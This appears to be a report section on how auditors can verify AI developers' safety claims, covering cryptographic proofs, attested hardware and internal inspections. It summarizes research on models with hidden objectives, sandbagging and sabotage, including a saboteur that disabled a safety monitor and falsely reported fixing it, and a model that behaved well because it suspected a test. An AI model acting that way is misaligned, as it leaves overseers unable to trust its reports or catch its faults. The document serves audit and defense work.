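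A commitment to a model's weights is a hash of them, and it matters who calculates it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving a model's answers, states that the company running the model must never supply the commitment that others check against. If the weights are public, anyone can recalculate the hash. If they are private, only the developer can, unless an evaluator on site calculates it from the files on the servers that customers use. Without that on-site calculation, a private model's commitment shows only that the developer used the same model throughout.

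### Proving that a model gave an answer

An auditor without access to a private model's weights can't rerun the model to check whether the committed weights produced a given answer. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer show that it computed the answer correctly from those weights while keeping them secret.

This is possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where each letter is a grid. The auditor picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If each grid has 5,000 rows and columns, the full product takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes about 75 million. Proof systems work with remainders after division by a large prime number. If the prime is about two billion, as in Solberg's system,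 a wrong C has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing this check.

A full proof combines many such checks and adds others for the steps that aren't multiplications. The developer derives the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't choose convenient ones, and the auditor doesn't have to be online to pick them. Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 2^−103, given standard assumptions about the hash function.

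Until recently these proofs were far too slow for large models. The best-known system of 2024, zkLLM, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, still worked at the scale of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. That changed in November 2026, when Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. According to Anthropic's comparison, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) with the same model.

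The table gives the measured costs. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the zkLLM figures come from a test in the March paper.

| System | Model | Time to prove, on one GPU | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
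| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion work on each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in bulk | 19 MB | 17–21 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

With Sable, proving an answer still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it, and with FlashProve roughly 70 to 95 times as long. This is too slow to give every customer a proof, but an audit involves far fewer questions. Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. A benchmark of 1,000 such questions would therefore keep one GPU busy for 26 hours and cost about $64, a small amount for an audit that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The auditor would need 141 GB of storage and about five hours on one processor core to check the proofs.

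Sable doesn't hide the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct them, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and according to Infobae, the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, which is too short for most conversations and nearly all software tasks.

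### The proved model and the served model

For an auditor, the most serious limitation is that both systems' proofs cover a modified version of the model. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding varies slightly with the chip and the order of additions. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so both systems use a model converted to whole numbers. In Solberg's conversion of Qwen2.5, the most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3 percent of positions. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

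A developer could solve this by serving customers the whole-number version, which Solberg shows can run at a reasonable speed. Otherwise the auditor has a proof about a model that is similar to the product but not identical. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the researchers compared 192 ordinary floating-point replies with FlashProve's whole-number model, and none matched that model's top choice at every position. An honest developer would therefore fail a strict check on its existing logs. A looser check that allows some deviation would also leave room for a dishonest developer to steer the answer.

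Liang Song claims to have removed this obstacle. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs for ordinary responses, including randomly sampled ones, that don't change how the provider runs its model. The result would matter a great deal to auditors if it held up, but Song is one independent researcher, and auditors should wait for someone else to reproduce it before relying on it. The company Attestable announced fast proofs in August 2026 but has not published its code. Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

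Even with an exact match, the auditor has to check what the proof covers. Solberg points out that a company could put hidden instructions before the question, so the auditor must receive the full text that the model read. In Solberg's account of FlashProve, a reply that has been cut short still passes the check, so a developer could remove the harmful end of an answer. Sable's proofs, by contrast, include the rule for when the model stops. The checking software could also be wrong. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

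A developer can also hide harmful answers by refusing to return them. When a model picks its words at random, the auditor supplies a random number that determines the picks. A developer that dislikes the resulting answer can report a technical fault and wait for a new number. If the model gives harmful help 30 percent of the time, one unpenalized retry lowers the measured rate to 9 percent, and two lower it to 2.7 percent. Solberg suggests counting refusals, and the auditor could score every unexplained failure as a harmful answer.

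Proofs of the answers are enough if the auditor wrote the questions and receives every answer, because it can then do the scoring itself. To prove a score on its own private test, the developer also has to commit to the questions and the scoring code beforehand. Otherwise it could write 20 tests and prove only its score on the easiest.

### Cheaper checks on a sample

A faster option for an auditor that can accept less certainty is to have a trusted party with the weights rerun some of the recorded requests and compare the results. *TOPLOC* (2025) makes this practical by storing a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal activations for every 32 tokens. In its experiments, this method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Embedded evaluators who can use the weights on site could do this now, without any cryptographic proof.

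Another option is to prove only part of each calculation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the developer commits to the results of all the layers and then proves that it computed a random few correctly. The largest test used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, but only in a single run. If the auditor checks 8 of a model's 80 layers for each answer, and the developer changes an answer by tampering with one layer, the auditor would catch this only 10 percent of the time. If the developer did this to 20 answers, the auditor would have about an 88 percent chance of catching at least one. The auditor should choose the layers only after the developer has committed, because a developer that knew the choice would tamper with the others.

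### A benchmark run inside attested hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that the owner of the machine can't read or alter what runs inside. The processor can also use a secret key built into the chip to sign a report, called an attestation, that identifies the code it loaded. The chip's maker publishes a matching key that lets anyone check the signature.

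Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that uses enclaves for AI benchmarks when neither side trusts the other. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see its questions. Suppose the developer claims that its model refuses at least 99 percent of harmful requests, and the auditor has 500 private questions. An audit based on their design could go like this:

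1. The developer publishes the hash of its weights. The auditor publishes the hash of its questions and scoring code, so that neither side can change anything later.
2. The enclave starts from a software image that both sides have inspected. It creates a new pair of encryption keys, one public and one secret, and the processor signs a report containing the hash of the image and the public key.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the image's hash with the one they expect. They now know that only this software, in this enclave, can read what they encrypt with the public key.
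4. The developer sends its encrypted weights and the auditor sends its encrypted questions and scoring code.
5. The enclave decrypts both, calculates their hashes, and runs the test in a sealed compartment so that nothing in the model or the scoring code can interfere with the rest.
6. The processor signs a statement that contains the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, say 497 refusals out of 500. The statement goes into a public log.
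7. The auditor checks the signature and confirms that both hashes match the ones published in step 1.

The auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. The result is 99.4 percent. Schnabl and colleagues add a stage for customers. Before the service answers anyone, a second enclave confirms that the loaded model has the audited hash, and each reply comes with an attestation. This would show whether customers are getting the audited model, which comparisons with the public product can't settle.

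Their prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU. If the 500 answers averaged 200 tokens, the test would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with about 8 minutes and 12 cents on the GPU. That makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. The paper reports 21.7 times, which matches its prices for an ordinary CPU without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

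The method is affordable at these prices, but model size limits its use. The prototype had to use a compressed model because the enclave's memory was limited. In May 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization, co-hosted a workshop on verifying AI development. Its summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes current protected hardware as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The method therefore works today for small models and could soon work for medium ones, but the models of the developers whose claims matter most are too large for it.

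Physical access is a worse problem in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing. Enclaves mainly protect a customer's data from the company that owns the machine, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around them. The developer being audited may own the data center and have long, unsupervised access to the chips. FAR.AI's summary mentions enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least record them. The auditor could also insist on running the test in a third party's data center.

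It also has to trust the maker of the chip, which may not be neutral. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. But breaking the security of any one maker's hardware would expose the weights and the questions.

### Evidence of how a model was trained

Some safety claims are about how a model was trained, for example that training put negligible pressure on its chain of thought. An auditor can't test such a claim with a proof about the finished model, but might be able to with a record of training.

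The developer would commit to the training data, the code, and a checkpoint every few hours. The auditor would choose some intervals, repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint, and compare the result with the later one. Since chips round numbers differently, the repeated run normally drifts from the original even if everyone is honest. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* solved this in 2024 for three types of Nvidia GPU, using extra precision during training and a record of how the original run rounded borderline numbers. The largest model tested had 117 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than today's leading models.

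Repeating a random 1 percent of the training intervals would take about 1 percent of the original computing, or perhaps $1 million for a $100 million run. But any particular interval would have only a 1 percent chance of being repeated, including one in which the developer trained the model to deliberately fail a test for dangerous capabilities. Late training is usually cheaper than early training and affects behavior more directly, so the auditor should probably check all of the final stage and only sample the rest.

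Cryptographic proofs of training would let the auditor check training steps without seeing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handled models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, it took 130.6 seconds to prove the calculation for one 512-token passage. Training runs can use a trillion tokens or more. At that speed, one prover would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens, so in practice any such scheme can prove only a sample of the passages.

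Complete proofs would still leave gaps. A developer could commit to a file labeled "filtered web text" that contains something else, and the auditor would have to read samples to find out. The developer could also start from a checkpoint it had already trained in secret, which the auditor can prevent by requiring the run to start from random weights that the auditor can regenerate. If the developer continues training after the last checkpoint it declared, the auditor can detect this by comparing that checkpoint's hash with the deployed model's.

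### Counting computing power

Commitments and proofs do not reveal a model that the developer never mentions. But training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so the auditor can look for computing that nobody has accounted for.

As an invented example, suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its job records show 40 million for training, 22 million for serving customers and 5 million for experiments, which leaves 5 million. The missing hours could be idle time, repairs or an undeclared training run on about 7,000 chips. If each chip does 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent efficiency, that run could have used about 7 × 10^24 operations. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so a gap of this size over two months could hide the training of such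 a model.

The developer could hide the run by labeling it as customer service or by using chips that aren't on the list. Sellers' invoices and cloud companies' bills can help reveal unlisted chips. To check the labels, researchers want to use physical measurements. FAR.AI's summary describes early work on telling types of computing apart by how much power the chips draw. These readings are coarse, so they are less useful for catching small violations, but companies may accept them more easily because they reveal little about their methods.

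Another proposal at the workshop, from Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND, is for an auditor to fill the memory of a data center's chips with random data and check that the chips can promptly return any part of it on request. A model in training has to be held in that memory, so if the chips pass, there's no room for a hidden model while the test lasts. The method is attractive because it wouldn't require replacing the hardware, but it is still only a proposal.

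Compute accounting can only find large training runs. A little extra training to make an existing model perform worse on an auditor's test would go unnoticed among millions of unexplained chip-hours, so the auditor would have to find it by other means, such as a complete record of checkpoints and their hashes.

### How a valid proof can support a false claim

Suppose the benchmark from the worked example ended with 497 refusals out of 500, the signature is valid, and the hashes match. The developer announces that independent auditors have cryptographically verified its model's safety. That claim could still be false for several reasons.

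The developer may have committed to the wrong model, for example by training an unusually cautious checkpoint before the audit and publishing its hash. Every later step would be correct even though customers were using a different model. Attested replies to customers would expose this. Without them, the auditor should use the methods for detecting substitution to compare the audited model with the public product.

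The test may have been weak. If the 500 questions were blunt requests that any model would refuse, the result wouldn't show how the model responds to a skilled attacker who spends a week trying to get harmful answers. The enclave can keep the questions secret, but it can't ensure that they test the model well. It also can't stop the model from recognizing a test and behaving better than usual, and 500 harmful questions in a row inside a sealed compartment are easy to recognize as a test.

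The deployed system may differ from the audited one even if it uses the same model. The hash covers only the weights, so it would stay the same if the developer relaxed a filter or added a tool. The compressed Llama model in the prototype scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed one, so testing a compressed model for dangerous abilities might understate what the full model can do. Schnabl and colleagues let the processor certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but that doesn't prove the two behave alike. The developer should include the system prompt, filters and tool settings in the commitment. The audit's conclusion would then lapse as soon as any of them changed, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit findings in general.

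The hardware may also have failed to protect the test. If the developer extracts a chip's secret key, it can sign any score it likes, and the forgery will look genuine. Earlier results from that chip also become doubtful. Zero-knowledge proofs don't have this weakness, but they're slower and depend on complicated software that few people can check. For a sufficiently important claim, the auditor could use both.

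A developer could still hide bad runs. The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues publishes a result at the end, and their threat model excludes attacks that interrupt the service. A developer that controls the machine could guess from the response times that the test is going badly and stop it. It could also run the audit ten times and log only the best result. To prevent this, the log should record the start of every run, and the auditor should treat an unfinished run as a failure until the developer explains it.

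A careful auditor would therefore write something like "Assuming nobody has broken the processor's protection, the model with this hash refused 497 of our 500 questions on this date." The auditor would also need ordinary evidence to conclude that customers are safe.

### Whether the highest levels will be ready in 2027

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that their third assurance level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Since then, the methods have developed at very different speeds.

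In January, a proof of inference for even a short answer from a 400-billion-parameter model would have seemed hopeless, but by November Anthropic's FlashProve prototype was proving about 110 tokens a second on one GPU. This still falls short of auditing a real product, because the prototype can't handle long tasks and Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use it in its commercial services. It seems plausible that by late 2027 an auditor could verify which model answered a set of test questions, at least if the developer is willing to run a whole-number version of the model.

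The third level depends less on cryptography than on deep access and a lead auditor who has worked with the company for several years. The closest arrangement, METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic, began only in October 2026 and excludes the model's architecture. A pilot of some third-level methods at one company is realistic in early 2027. Even a technical breakthrough wouldn't make a complete third-level audit realistic by then, because the auditors can't gain several years of experience in a few months.

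Late 2027 now looks too early for the fourth level, which was meant to detect even fairly small hidden training runs. Proofs of training have been produced for models of up to 13 billion parameters, and only for short passages. Protected hardware can't yet hold the largest models, and power measurement and memory tests are still research projects. The investment that the estimate assumed hasn't clearly arrived. Attestable raised $20 million, and the organizers of the May workshop offered research grants, but fitting sensors to working data centers would cost far more and need the developers' consent. Anthropic and Accenture have promised much larger sums, but for evaluation in general. The estimate could still prove right if a government or a treaty required such checks and paid for them.

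## Inspections that only the developer can carry out

Proofs and secure hardware can show which model a computer ran, but they reveal little about what the model learned in training or what it did on the company's own network. Answering those questions usually requires an inspection inside the company, which often only its staff can do. An auditor can still use the results if it understands why no outsider could have done the work and has some way to check the people who did.

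### When the developer has to inspect

| Condition | Example | What an outside auditor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The method works only if a trusted party has controlled the weights and training throughout | Checking a model that the developer trained on a customer's data | Confirm who held the weights; repeat some of the checks on site |
| The evidence exists only during training or internal use | Training data, discarded checkpoints, the model's work for employees | Have the developer keep records, and choose samples from them |
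| The response has to come within minutes | Stopping an agent that has escaped from a test | Stage drills and time the response |
| The material can't safely leave, or the work needs the developer's computers | Training a model to be as dangerous as possible, to see how bad it could get | Review the method and results; watch some of the work |
| The suspected party is someone else | A customer who supplies harmful training examples | Submit harmless planted examples from an ordinary account |
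| The law puts the duty on the developer | The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models | Check that the developer did the assessment and who saw the result |

A developer could also cite these conditions just to keep outsiders away, so the auditor should ask which one applies and do any of the work that condition doesn't cover. For example, the need to react within minutes doesn't justify withholding the logs a week later.

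In one 2026 incident, an auditor who received the logs once a week would have been days too late. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, because it believed it was in a simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, where the model's code stole credentials and got into further systems.

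The auditor can still find out afterwards how well the developer reacted. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the earliest of these incidents happened in April, although Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. An auditor should ask when the company noticed each one. The time from the harmful action to the first alarm measures the company's monitoring, and the time from the alarm to the end of the harm measures its response.

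Other evidence exists only in the training records. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favor a particular politician in certain conversations and behave normally otherwise. Five standard ways of questioning the models from outside failed to expose the loyalty until the auditor knew which politician it served, and even then none worked more than 17 percent of the time. Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model rated 100 randomly chosen training conversations by how worrying they looked, and it could pick out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than at higher proportions. An outside auditor could run this check on a sample, but a developer that had planted the loyalty could leave the planted examples out of it.

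Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained the models further itself to learn how dangerous a malicious person could make them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organizations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for such work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the experiments. Over several weeks, the assessors read test transcripts and recommended changes. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

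Publishing the rejected advice was good practice, and more developers should do it. But the assessors reviewed evidence that OpenAI had produced, so their approval shows that the method was sensible, not that OpenAI reported every result. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could repeat some of the work, which outsiders couldn't do with a closed model.

### Introspection adapters

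Developers often let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. The customer uploads the examples, and the developer runs the training and hosts the new model. A malicious customer could use this to teach a model something harmful, so the developer needs a way to find out what each new version has learned.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, describe a tool that gets a model to report this itself. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves when someone attaches it. The method has five steps:

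1. Choose a base model. Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.
2. Make hundreds of fine-tuned copies, each with a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home.
3. Train a single adapter on all of these copies, so that any copy with the adapter attached describes its own behavior when asked.
4. Train the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.
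5. Attach it to a new fine-tuned version of the same base model and ask whether that version does anything unusual.

The most relevant test used nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally in plain language. The training data for such a model looks either harmless or unreadable, so a check of the data might miss the attack. The researchers asked the adapter a fixed set of questions, condensed its answers into five guesses about each model, and repeated this five times. At least one guess was right 57.8 percent of the time, and the method succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's answers described the models' compliance with harmful requests but never the cipher.

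The adapter also raises many false alarms. If a model has none of the behaviors the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to report one of them anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer checks 10,000 customer models a month, that 10 of them are malicious, and that the adapter flags 58 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 6 malicious models and 500 harmless ones. A flag is therefore only a reason to look more closely, which the developer can do because it has the customer's training data and account history.

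### One tool, two threat models

After the paper appeared, critics showed that someone who controls a model's weights can make the adapter miss a hidden behavior without changing how the model acts. When they raised this with Shenoy, it turned out that the two sides had assumed different threat models. Shenoy's team had in mind a developer checking a model it has trained on a customer's data, while the critics were concerned with a buyer who receives finished weights from a supplier it doesn't trust.

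| | Developer checks a customer's version | Outsider checks a suspect's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the training | The developer | The suspect |
| What the suspect could change | The training examples | The examples and the weights, until handing them over |
| What it means if the adapter reports nothing | Some evidence that nothing is hidden | Almost nothing |
| What it means if the adapter reports something | A reason to investigate | A reason to investigate |

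The adapter was trained to recognize what ordinary fine-tuning does to one particular base model. If the developer starts from its own copy of that model, runs the training itself and keeps the result on its own servers, it knows that the new version was made by the kind of fine-tuning the adapter was trained to recognize. The customer can't do what the critics did. An outside auditor, however, doesn't know how the developer made the weights or what happened to them afterwards, and a developer with something to hide would try to defeat a check it knew was coming.

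The adapter can therefore be a sound check for the developer to use, although it isn't guaranteed to work. The cipher attacks came from earlier research, so they weren't designed to get past the adapter, and a customer who knows about the check might choose training examples that do. A developer that relies on the adapter should test it against deliberate attempts to evade it.

The distinction matters in an audit because the audited company may be the suspect. An auditor can give some weight to the company's use of an adapter to check its customers. But if the auditor worries that the company itself has hidden something in the model, the company is the untrusted supplier, and an adapter that flags nothing is no reassurance.

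Watching the company fine-tune a model would solve only part of this problem, because the adapter is much better at reporting what changed since the base model than what was already there. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviors both ways. The adapter reported them in 22 and 26 percent of answers when they were added to the base model later, but in only 8 and 10 percent when they were present from the start. This method would therefore be less likely to catch a company that hid something early in training.

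*WaXup* (2026), a follow-up from November, argues for doing this kind of inspection inside the company. Developers rarely train a base model because of the expense, but they fine-tune it hundreds of times, so a single tool could check every later release. The paper acknowledges that a tool for auditing unknown models would have to work on a much wider range of models. It also notes that AI systems are starting to edit weights directly, which would leave no training data to inspect. Developers would then depend more on examining the weights, and it would matter even more who had controlled them.

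### The hidden-objective game

A clean inspection report may mean that the model has no faults or that the inspectors weren't good enough to find them. Researchers can test for the second possibility with an auditing game, in which one team hides a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The organizers know what the fault is, so they can score the inspectors.

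Anthropic published the best-known game in March 2025. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how the company trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training, instead of serving its users. The researchers taught it 52 invented quirks of these reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, then trained it to hide this aim. Building the model took several months.

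Of the four teams that investigated, the three that had the model's weights and samples of its training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

The teams' success probably depended more on the training data than on inspecting the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, interprets the result this way and says that success depended heavily on the data samples. Some teams also examined the model's internal activations. Another useful method was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because it had been trained to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant.

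The auditing game may make auditors look better than they are. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors and found that those trained on written descriptions of the behavior were easier to catch than those trained on examples of it. Anthropic's 2025 model had learned partly from such descriptions, which would rarely accompany a real fault.

An outside auditor has more reason to worry about whether the samples can be trusted. Anthropic wanted the game to be fair, so it gave the teams data that contained the evidence. A developer hiding its own objective would have good reason to remove that evidence. If Anthropic had done so, the three winning teams would have had only the weights to work with. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, told VentureBeat that planting such an objective would be difficult without "arbitrary access to the internal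 structure of the training process". He was explaining why criminals couldn't easily copy the technique, but the developer's own staff do have that access.

### Later tests of the inspectors

In AuditBench, an AI agent investigates each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior is right. With ordinary chat access, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which generates many different openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse, and one that tried to push the model toward honesty lowered success to 22.3 percent. Shenoy and colleagues report 59 percent for their adapter on the same models, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool they tested. The adapter's lead may be very small, given the 58 percent in the original study.

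Even under a generous scoring rule, roughly two in five hidden behaviors therefore went undiscovered, although each model had been trained to have only one. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a better result for an Anthropic agent, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. With so few models, the confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent, so the two results are compatible.

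In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute gave its inspectors five models. Some deliberately did badly on certain tests, which is known as sandbagging. The others had odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, to tempt the inspectors into false accusations. After 160 hours, the inspectors had classified only one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin for each model.

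Taylor and colleagues say their setup resembles a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, because the team hiding the faults could train the models however it liked. The result is therefore one of the most relevant for an auditor who suspects the developer. The experiment was small, with one team of inspectors and five models in the main game, so it shows that skilled people can fail but not how often.

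The game did produce one useful method. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test restored its full performance on that test. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so the method was poor at identifying sandbagging models, but an auditor measuring dangerous abilities may not need to know why a model underperformed. If the developer lets the auditor train the model briefly before testing, the auditor gets a better estimate of what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might resist this training better than the models they trained.

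Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release inspection. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. When someone asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, it disabled the part that detected misbehavior and reported that it had fixed the problem. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A human researcher then had two hours to judge the results and identified all five models correctly.

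The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the bad transcripts individually, but its summary left them out, and their scores were lost in averages over thousands of transcripts. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An auditor who receives only a developer's summary and averages should therefore ask for the worst-scoring transcripts too.

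This test also shows why some inspections need internal material. The saboteurs misbehaved much more on Anthropic's own projects than elsewhere, so an outside tester without realistic examples of that work might have seen little wrong.

But the test doesn't settle the most serious doubts about such assessments. The researchers didn't train the saboteurs to hide what they did or to behave better during tests. In one transcript, though, a saboteur refused an unauthorized request after reasoning that it might be in a test and that refusing might earn it trust. A model that did this consistently might pass the inspection, which is much like METR's worry about Claude Opus 4.6. Treutlein and colleagues list subtle sabotage, concealment and test awareness as the next things to study. Until someone studies them, a clean result is good evidence against a clumsy saboteur but much weaker evidence against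 a careful one.

### Internal audit teams and legal duties

Someone inside the company also has to check whether its inspectors follow their own rules. Large companies usually give this job to an internal audit team, which examines other departments and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outside checks on AI companies examined how the whole company manages risk, rather than only specific technical claims.

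Such a team could be in-house, hired from outside, or a mixture. An in-house team knows the company and can see sensitive material without it leaving the premises, but outsiders may feel that the company is auditing itself. A hired team looks more independent, but the company has to share secrets with it, and it may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues think a mixture offers the best balance. A permanent head of audit would choose outside specialists for particular jobs and could restrict the most sensitive material to a few employees.

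Clean internal audit reports can be misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written procedures for handling security risks, but it left known weaknesses unrepaired and attackers used them. An internal auditor who read only the procedures would have found them in order. Similarly, an AI company could have a well-written rule for stopping dangerous agents but no one on duty at night to apply it.

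EU law makes some self-assessment compulsory. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to evaluate the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment requires companies that sign it to decide who is responsible for assessing their risk management, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose whether insiders or outsiders do the assessment.

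A company can therefore meet this commitment with a team that its own managers appoint. That's a reasonable way to assign responsibility, because the company is best placed to know its own risks and can't later claim that the job belonged to someone else, but it doesn't make the assessment independent. An auditor should treat a document written to satisfy Article 55 like any other document from the developer, except that the developer can be fined for giving the Commission false information.

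### How an auditor can rely on the developer's inspection

The auditor should get the developer to write down its thresholds before the inspection starts. Taylor and colleagues did this for their game. To win, the inspectors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 percent to every model that was sandbagging and at most 50 percent to every model that was not, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee judged clear. Without these rules, they could have described two right answers out of five as promising.

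Anthropic's saboteur test shows where a threshold would help. The researcher was more than 97 percent sure about each saboteur and would have tried hard to block its release. He put the chance of sabotage below 50 percent for the benign models but saw some red flags. In a real audit, a developer under pressure to ship could find reasons to release a model that its inspector considered 40 percent likely to be a saboteur. If the threshold were written down and shared with the auditor, the auditor could at least see that the developer had breached it.

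Planted faults are the best test of whether the inspectors would notice a problem. The auditor arranges for some models, logs or incidents to contain a known fault and counts how many of these faults the inspectors find. If they find them all, the table shows the lowest detection rate that the auditor can claim with 95 percent confidence.

| Planted faults, all found | Detection rate is at least |
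|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

By this measure, catching three saboteurs out of three is weaker evidence than it sounds. The detection rates also apply only to faults like the planted ones. If every planted fault is crude, the test doesn't measure how well inspectors catch subtle ones, so the auditor should include some that it expects them to miss. It should also include clean cases, because otherwise inspectors could score perfectly by flagging everything.

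The inspectors shouldn't know when a test is happening. Anthropic's researcher knew he was playing a game and may have been more alert than he would be on the fifth routine inspection of the month. Surprise tests are easiest to arrange for customer fine-tuning. The auditor can open an ordinary account, upload examples that teach a model a harmless quirk, and see whether the developer's checks find it. The contract's consent to test accounts should cover this, and the auditor should delete the model afterwards. Planting a fault in one of the developer's internal models requires help from a few employees, and the auditor should record who knew.

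The auditor can test incident response in the same way, with a drill. It could have an agent in a sealed test network try to reach a forbidden address, then time how long the staff take to notice and stop it. Internal audit can't do this by reading reports, and even its rapid reviews take about six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues.

An auditor can check whether the developer reported its inspections honestly by picking a random sample from a complete list and rerunning them on site. If the developer had misreported 10 percent of its inspections, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one misreported inspection. But rerunning an inspection also repeats its design flaws. If the auditor had rerun Anthropic's automated agent and read only its summary, it would probably have missed the same two saboteurs. For a few cases, the auditor should start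 from the raw transcripts and reach its own verdict before looking at the developer's.

Some work, such as OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, is too expensive to repeat, but the auditor can have someone watch part of it. An observer can see whether the staff follow the written plan, how many attempts they make and whether they give up early. The observer should choose which days to attend, because a developer that knows the schedule can behave well only on those days. Watching won't reveal that the team is working on the wrong checkpoint, so the observer also needs to compare the hash of the weights with the hash the developer committed to.

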